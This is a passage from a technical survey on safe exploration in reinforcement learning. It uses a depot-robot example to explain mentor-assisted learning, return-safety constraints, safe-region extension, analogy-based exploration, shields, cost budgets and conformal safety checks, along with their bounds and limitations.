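| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | follow one fixed rule from a learnable class | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | chance of catastrophe at most T^(−1/(2n+1)) above the mentor's |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | the same | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | total reward at most T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) below the mentor's |

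Only Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible reward with a mediocre helper, but it needs a finite list of hypotheses and a very long horizon. Even if the theorem's unspecified constant were 1, with two hypotheses, two actions and p = 0.5, the bound would guarantee a loss below 5 per cent only for horizons of at least 28 million steps. Doubling the number of hypotheses multiplies that minimum horizon by more than 64.

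Cohen and Hutter's performance result compares the agent with the mentor starting from the agent's current state. A wrecked robot would therefore satisfy it, since the mentor could do no better from there. Their protection against traps comes entirely from the separate result about unprecedented events.

The 2025 algorithm needs its mentor more often as the number of dimensions grows. Over a million steps, the rate in the table means calling the mentor on about 3 per cent of steps in one dimension, 10 per cent in two and 32 per cent in five. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest starting it with existing records so that the mentor doesn't have to cover every kind of situation in person.

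### Helpers who make mistakes

A single mistake by the advisor can defeat Kosoy's algorithm. Suppose hypothesis B is true, with x = 0.12, and the advisor takes "short" once by accident. The robot probably survives the trip, but it now rules out B and regards "short" as safe. It keeps taking that route and is wrecked after about eight more trips on average. Until the wreck, the robot sees nothing that is impossible under hypothesis A. The owner can't solve this by including a small advisor error rate in B, because the algorithm assumes that any action the advisor might take is safe.

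If the mentor mistakenly chooses "short", that creates a precedent, and Cohen and Hutter's theorem no longer rules out their agent repeating the mistake. Plaut and colleagues' results allow for a fallible mentor but guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one. Plaut and colleagues advise against applications where no available mentor is nearly always safe.

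Consistent errors are worse than random ones. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) found that, for simulated agents learning from an expert's data, an expert who made random mistakes was useless at worst. An adversarial expert who rarely gave true data left the agent worse off than having no expert, because the data suggested a different environment.

The owner can detect a helper's random errors by asking the same question twice. If a helper picks the wrong one of two routes 5 per cent of the time, independently, two answers to the same question disagree 9.5 per cent of the time. Asking thirty questions twice each then gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one disagreement. Repeating questions doesn't reveal consistent errors, so to find those the owner needs a second helper or must check the answers against results.

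If results are available, the agent can learn to correct the helper. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) uses one model to learn how to correct each expert's answers in different contexts and another to estimate beforehand whether an answer is worth requesting. Its regret bound accounts for both badly chosen questions and errors made while learning the corrections. This suits frequent decisions where mistakes do little harm, but at a trap, finding out that the helper was wrong may mean losing the robot.

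### Helpers who are slow

All four guarantees assume that the helper responds before anything else happens. At D the robot can wait, but one step of delay per job lowers the value of "long" from 0.905 to 0.860, which is less than the 0.88 for "short". This loss fades if the robot asks less and less often. A helicopter in the middle of a flip can't wait, and by the time an answer arrives, it applies to a state that has passed.

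To detect this problem, the owner can log the state when the robot asks a question and again when the helper answers. If the two states often differ in ways that would change the answer, the robot has to ask earlier, from a state where it can safely stop, or the helper has to watch continuously and take over without being asked. The second option relies on the helper to notice danger in time. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never choose it.

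### Helpers who never visit the difficult states

A skilled teacher rarely gets into trouble and so rarely demonstrates how to get out of it. A robot that imitates the teacher but has a 1 per cent chance per step of straying from the demonstrated states has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 100 steps. After that, it has no example to follow. Abbeel and Ng's loop collects records in such states, but only when the robot itself fails.

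The expert can instead take over in states that the learner reaches. In AggreVaTe, an algorithm from *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014), the learner runs its own policy until a random moment, tries one action and hands control to the expert. The total cost from then on shows how good the action was when the expert acts afterwards, so the learner can find out which mistakes an expert can still repair. But if an action makes a crash inevitable, the learner finds this out by crashing. At the depot, it would learn about "short" only by sending robots that way.

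*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) similarly changes the loop of fitting and testing. In each round, half of the new data come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over states and actions, which the owner can choose to include states the teacher seldom visits. The method's guarantee depends on how well the best model in the chosen family fits all the data collected, so no model has to be exactly right.

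Distance to the nearest demonstration is a useful warning that the helper's experience doesn't match the robot's. The mismatch shows up when the robot spends a growing share of its time far from all the demonstrations, or when its rate of questions doesn't fall. This only works if the distance reflects the differences that matter. A robot whose sensors can't detect ice will treat an icy day as familiar and won't ask for help. The random questions in the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues offer some protection, because they sometimes reveal that the helper would have acted differently in a state the robot treats as familiar.

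An agent without a helper may still be able to decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies one-step decisions in which the agent has a policy that works on familiar inputs and can abstain on the rest. If every input is far from the familiar ones, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would be beneficial, and no algorithm can make its average loss approach zero. If the inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, a cautious algorithm can make the average loss approach zero, although the bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

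## Keeping the remaining trials safe

An owner who has used every available record, simulator and helper may still need some trials in the real system. Coarse knowledge of the dangers can keep these trials from doing lasting harm. For example, a rover's owner may know how steep a slope the rover can climb but lack an accurate map, and the depot's owner knows that "short" can wreck a robot but not how often.

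### Being able to return

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return home. It does not assume ergodicity, so a robot may reach states from which it cannot get back. An exploration policy has a safety level of 0.98 if a robot following it and recalled at a random moment could get home with probability at least 0.98, averaged over its owner's beliefs about how the system works.

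This definition of safety applies to policies, not single actions. Suppose the depot's robot returns to D after each delivery and x is 0.12. A policy that takes the short route once meets a level of 0.85, but one that takes it twice doesn't, because the robot survives both trips only 77 per cent of the time.

The robot also needs a single return policy that it can follow without knowing which of the owner's beliefs is true. Suppose a yard has two gates, one leading home and the other into a pit, and the robot can't tell them apart. A way home exists, but the robot has only an even chance of choosing it.

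Planning with average probabilities would be another mistake. Suppose a door on a robot's way home either always opens when pushed or never does, and the robot's owner considers both equally likely. In the average model, each push works half the time, so a robot that keeps pushing is certain to get home eventually. Under the owner's actual beliefs, it has a 50 per cent chance of never getting back.

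Moldovan and Abbeel prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy meets a given safety level. They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It uses the average probabilities P̄ but adds a correction for each action:

σ(s,a) = Σ over s′ of E[ min(0, P(s′|s,a) − P̄(s′|s,a)) ]

where E is the average over the owner's beliefs about P. The correction is zero if the owner knows the probabilities and negative otherwise. For a door that always opens with probability p and otherwise never does, it is −2p(1−p) per push. The calculated chance v of getting home then satisfies

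v = −2p(1−p) + p + (1−p)·v

which gives v = 1 − 2(1−p). The true chance is p, so the method doubles the chance of failure. With p = 0.8, it calculates 0.6 and would keep the robot away from the door at a safety level of 0.7, which the door actually meets.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. For every state, find the return policy with the highest corrected chance of getting home. This is an ordinary planning problem.
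2. Among the exploration policies that meet the safety level under the corrected calculation, find the one with the highest reward plus exploration bonus. Linear programming can solve this problem.
3. Take one action, update the beliefs with what the robot observes, and plan again.

The bonus can come from R-max or a similar algorithm. The beliefs must link different states, because the robot has to learn about a place before entering it.

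Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method in a simulation of a rover on Mars, based on height data for a real area of 2 km by 1 km. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. It could measure the heights around it, more accurately nearby than far away. After 15,000 steps, the results were:

| Safety level | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain (entropy) | Planning time per step |
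|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| no constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. A rover that met a safety level of 0.98 only in the average model did equally badly. So on terrain with traps, a safety constraint can help a rover explore as well as protect it.

The guarantee is weaker over a long mission because the published algorithm treats the robot's current position as its new home each time it plans, so each plan can add new risk. If 100 successive plans each carried the full 2 per cent risk of failure allowed, the chance of avoiding every failure would be 13 per cent.

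### Extending a safe region

Another approach starts from a small region that the owner knows is safe and extends it. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause did this in 2016 for robots when it is known exactly where each action leads but not which places are dangerous. The robot measures a quantity related to safety, such as the firmness of the ground. A Gaussian process, which is a statistical model, then predicts this quantity for nearby places, with a margin of error. The robot enters a new place only if it can get back and the lowest plausible value there is acceptable.

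The idea is simplest with a fixed limit instead of the statistical model. Suppose firmness changes by at most 0.1 per metre and the robot needs at least 0.5. A reading of 0.9 at the depot shows that everywhere within 4 metres is safe. If the robot then measures 0.8 at a distance of 4 metres, it can safely go another 3 metres.

Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, consider robots that don't know where their actions lead. They assume that each action always has the same result in the same state, and that the owner knows a constant L such that

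distance between results ≤ L · distance between starting states

when the robot takes the same action from two states. A similar limit applies to similar actions from the same state. A state is safe if some action is certain to bring the robot from there into the region already known to be safe.

In one of their examples, a robot jumps along a line. The ground is firm between −3 and 3, then increasingly muddy, and from 9 outwards the robot can't move at all. L is 3. Suppose the robot has jumped 3 to the left from position 3 and landed at 0. From position 4, the same jump must land within 3 of 0, which is on firm ground. Position 4 is therefore safe, although the robot has never been there. (In fact, the mud would shorten the jump and the robot would land at 1.5.)

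For each experiment, the robot follows a known route and then takes one uncertain action whose possible results are all safe. It chooses the experiment it expects to reduce its total uncertainty most per step. Choosing the experiment expected to enlarge the safe region most worked less well. On simulated hills, a robot using that rule stayed within a strip 0.1 wide from its 220th action to its 2,000th.

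Bıyık and colleagues tested only simulated robots that moved along a line. In the hilly example, no method found the whole safe region within 600 actions. The number of states on the region's boundary also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so their method is better suited to problems with a few variables than to a robot with many joints.

### Practising on analogous actions

A tightrope walker can practise on a wire near the ground before crossing between two buildings. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, apply this idea to systems in which the results of actions depend on chance. Their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), needs:

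- a starting set of state-action pairs within which the robot can move freely without danger
- the rewards, with negative values for dangerous actions
- analogies that match each outcome of one action with an outcome of another, and a limit Δ on the sum of the differences between the matched probabilities
- the lower limit on the probability of possible outcomes, earlier called p_min and here written τ.

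Suppose the robot has to cross a narrow bridge. The owner paints a strip of the same width on the depot floor, so that leaving the strip corresponds to falling off the bridge. If τ = 0.05, then 59 practice runs without leaving the strip give 95 per cent confidence that the robot's probability of leaving it on any one run is below τ.

If Δ is τ/4, or 0.0125, the chance of a fall can be at most 0.00625, because moving probability from one outcome to another counts twice in the sum. But any possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.05, so a fall must be impossible.

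ASE uses such conclusions in a loop:

1. Make an optimistic plan for reaching the highest reward.
2. If the plan stays within the state-action pairs known to be safe, follow it.
3. Otherwise, find the actions in the plan whose safety is still unproven, and practise safe actions that provide information about them.
4. Add an action to the safe set once the data show that the robot can always get back from its outcomes. Then plan again.

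Roderick and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the robot never takes a dangerous action and acts suboptimally on only a polynomial number of steps. The safety guarantee covers the whole run, however long it lasts, which matters because a fixed chance of an accident at every step would eventually make an accident certain.

The proof requires that whenever the robot could safely extend its set, every action on the way back have an analogous action in the current set, with Δ no greater than τ/4. The bound on suboptimal steps, which Roderick and colleagues did not try to make tight, is also very large. For the depot's five states, with γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, it allows on the order of a billion trials of each state-action pair, ignoring constants.

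"Near-optimal" here means close to the best policy that can always return to the starting set. ASE would therefore never send the depot's robot along the short route, even if x were 0.05 and that route were worth more than the long one.

In simulations of a grid of islands and a platform game, algorithms without a safety restriction often entered unsafe states:

| Algorithm | Unsafe states, islands | Unsafe states, platform game |
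|---|---|---|
| optimistic learner (MBIE) | 85 | 83 |
| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| ASE | 0 | 0 |

Versions of R-max and ε-greedy restricted to ASE's safe set also had no accidents, but they took far more suboptimal actions than ASE. Staying within the safe set prevented accidents, and planning towards the goal reduced the amount of exploration.

### Shields

A shield is a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks those that break a safety rule. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described strict shields for reinforcement learning in 2018, and Nils Jansen and colleagues published a probabilistic form in 2020. The designer has to model only the part of the system that affects safety. For a warehouse robot, the model might include the positions of the robot and of people nearby, but not the orders or rewards.

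The algorithm for building a strict shield starts with all the states that aren't forbidden. It repeatedly removes any state where every action might lead outside the remaining set, until nothing changes. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are in the final set. This resembles the earlier graph algorithm for reaching a goal, but a shield doesn't require progress, so if a robot could wait at D, the shield would let it wait there for ever.

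At the depot, the only forbidden state is X. "Short" may lead there, so a strict shield blocks it, whatever the value of x. The robot then never learns x, which it doesn't need to know, but it can push at the door as often as necessary to learn y without any wrecks.

A probabilistic shield compares each action's risk with a limit. The risk is the lowest probability of an accident that the robot can achieve after taking the action, usually within a fixed number of steps. The table also includes the dangerous depot, where a push can wreck the robot, with y = 0.1 and a wreck probability of 0.02 per push. It counts all pushes until the robot either reaches G or is wrecked:

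| Route | Risk of a wreck | Strict shield | 10% limit | 15% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | 12% | blocks | blocks | allows |
| long, original depot | 0% | allows | allows | allows |
| long, dangerous depot | 17% | blocks | blocks | blocks |

With a 15 per cent limit, the robot may use either route at the original depot but only the short one at the dangerous depot. The stricter shields block both routes at the dangerous depot. A designer can prevent this by always allowing the safest action and any others whose risk is at most, say, 1.2 times as high. This rule blocks the short route at the original depot, because the lowest risk there is zero.

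If the owner knows only a range for x, the shield should use the upper end. For example, if x is between 0.05 and 0.30, a shield with a 15 per cent limit blocks "short". The limit applies to each decision separately, so a learner that keeps taking a permitted risk can still wreck many robots unless the owner also limits the number of trips.

Penalties offer weaker protection than shields because the agent receives a penalty only after breaking a rule, whereas a shield can prevent the first violation. Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, write safety rules as a small state machine that penalises the agent for breaking them. A rule can depend on what the agent has already done. In one game, touching lava is unsafe until the agent has collected wood and visited a workbench.

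### Limiting the expected harm

When accidents are harmful but not disastrous, an owner may prefer to set a budget for them. Bossens and Bishop (2022), in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E4)*, add such a budget to E3. As soon as exploring unknown states might exceed the budget, their algorithm switches to an "escape" policy that returns to known states as quickly as possible. The algorithm plans this policy for the worst model that fits the data.

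Bossens and Bishop prove that, with high probability, their algorithm keeps the expected discounted cost within the budget throughout learning and finds a near-optimal policy in polynomial time. They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in a bounded average time, so the method suits costs such as energy or wear, but not damage that permanently disables the agent.

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, limit the expected cost of each run. The agent explores before it knows the rewards, but it knows the costs and starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit by at least a known margin κ. Their algorithm, SWEET, works as follows:

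1. Run the baseline policy until its estimated cost is accurate enough.
2. List the policies whose estimated cost, plus a margin of error, is within the limit.
3. Run the listed policy whose value is most uncertain, update the model and make a new list.
4. Stop when the margin of error is small for every listed policy. Once the rewards are known, plan with the resulting model.

For finite state spaces, if only exploration has to be safe, the number of runs is on the order of

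(HS²A/Δ²) · (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

apart from logarithmic factors, where Δ is the gap between the limit and the lowest possible expected cost. Without a safety limit, the corresponding number is HS²A/ε². Both formulas depend in the same way on the number of states and actions and the length of a run, which is why the title promises "nearly no" extra trials.

However, the promise depends on wide safety margins. Suppose the depot's owner allows an expected wreck rate of 5 per cent per job and starts with the long route, which never wrecks a robot. Δ and κ are then both about 0.05, and with ε = 0.05 the formula gives about 800 times as many runs as it would without a limit on wrecks.

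The limit also doesn't reduce the number of robots wrecked while learning x. With x = 0.12, the robot can take "short" on at most 42 per cent of jobs. It still needs 738 short trips to estimate x within 0.05, spread over at least 1,771 jobs.

### Learning from a safe policy

An owner with a controller that never causes accidents can use it to collect all the data. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) assumes that such a controller exists and that it varies its actions enough to provide useful information. This controller, called the behaviour policy, π_b, doesn't have to perform well.

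As in offline learning, the learner may overrate actions that the controller never takes. To reduce this error, Lim and colleagues update each action value towards

r + γ · λ · ln Σ π_b(a|s′) · exp(Q(s′,a)/λ)

where the sum runs over the actions in the next state s′. In the calculation, they give every action a small positive probability under π_b. The final policy chooses actions in proportion to π_b(a|s)·exp(Q(s,a)/λ), so an action that the controller rarely takes needs a much higher value to be chosen often. A large λ keeps the new policy close to the controller.

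Suppose the depot's controller always takes "long". The learner estimates this route at 0.905 and wrongly assumes that "short" is worth 1. If the calculation gives "short" a probability of 0.01 under π_b, the final policy takes "short" 2.5 per cent of the time with λ = 0.1, but 99 per cent of the time with λ = 0.01. So the owner has to check the learned policy before using it, even if the controller collected all the data safely.

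Lim and colleagues tested the method on two standard problems, a frozen lake with holes and a pole balanced on a cart. The method usually learned better policies than the controllers that supplied the data, but it was too cautious and performed poorly when it had to infer the controller from recorded data and the actions were continuous.

### Checking a learned policy

One way to check a learned policy is to predict its path and leave a margin for error. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to calculate the margin. With 900 comparable test runs, for example, the margin is the 811th smallest of the model's prediction errors. The error in a new run will be no larger than this with a probability of at least 90 per cent, whatever the system or model.

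Ma and colleagues then predict the path from each of 2,000 starting states and check whether any state within the margin is unsafe. With N starting states, of which V pass, the probability that a run stays safe for the chosen number of steps is at least

( V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) ) · (1−α) · (1−δ)

where α is the permitted error rate of the margin. With N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, as in the experiments, the bound can't exceed 0.83, even if every starting state passes. A stronger guarantee requires a smaller α, which makes the margin wider.

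In the pole-balancing problem, Ma and colleagues' method could guarantee safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, while other methods had no useful guarantee beyond 20. Two other methods gave similarly long guarantees for simulated drones, but only because the drones learned to stay almost still.

The guarantee covers the finished policy but not the learning process, which begins with random actions. An owner can train the policy in a simulator, but the test runs that determine the margin must take place on the real machine, which means hundreds of trials with a policy that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

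### When the safety knowledge is wrong

All of these guarantees depend on knowledge that the owner supplies. For a shield, the most serious error is omitting a possible outcome. As with the graph algorithm, the calculation does not reveal the omission, so the owner may not discover it until there is a wreck.

A wrong similarity limit can give earlier warning. Suppose the owner of the jumping robot believes L is 0.5 when it is 3. After the jump from position 3 to 0, every position up to 9 appears safe, but a robot that jumps straight to 9 will be stuck there.

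If the robot first moves only to position 4 and jumps back by 3, it lands at 1.5 instead of within 0.5 of 0. This shows that L must be at least 1.5. The owner should therefore make the robot extend its region in small steps and check the limit against every pair of observations. Small steps don't help if the ground changes suddenly, as at the edge of a cliff.

Analogies can also leave out something important. If wind affects the bridge but not the painted strip indoors, more practice on the strip can't reveal the danger. Setting τ too high causes a different error. If the robot slips with probability 0.01 on both the strip and the bridge, it has a 55 per cent chance of completing 59 practice runs without slipping. If it does, an owner using τ = 0.05 would wrongly conclude that a fall is impossible, and the robot would fall once in 100 crossings on average.

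The starting region is the hardest part to test by exploration, since the robot relies on it from the first step. Records of normal operation are better evidence of its safety. If they show 3,000 steps without an accident, the 3/n rule puts the risk below about 0.1 per cent per step, with 95 per cent confidence. But at a risk of 0.1 per cent per step, the chance of at least one accident in the next 1,000 steps is 63 per cent. When an accident would be disastrous, the owner also needs a physical reason to believe that the region is safe, such as that the robot moves too slowly to damage itself.
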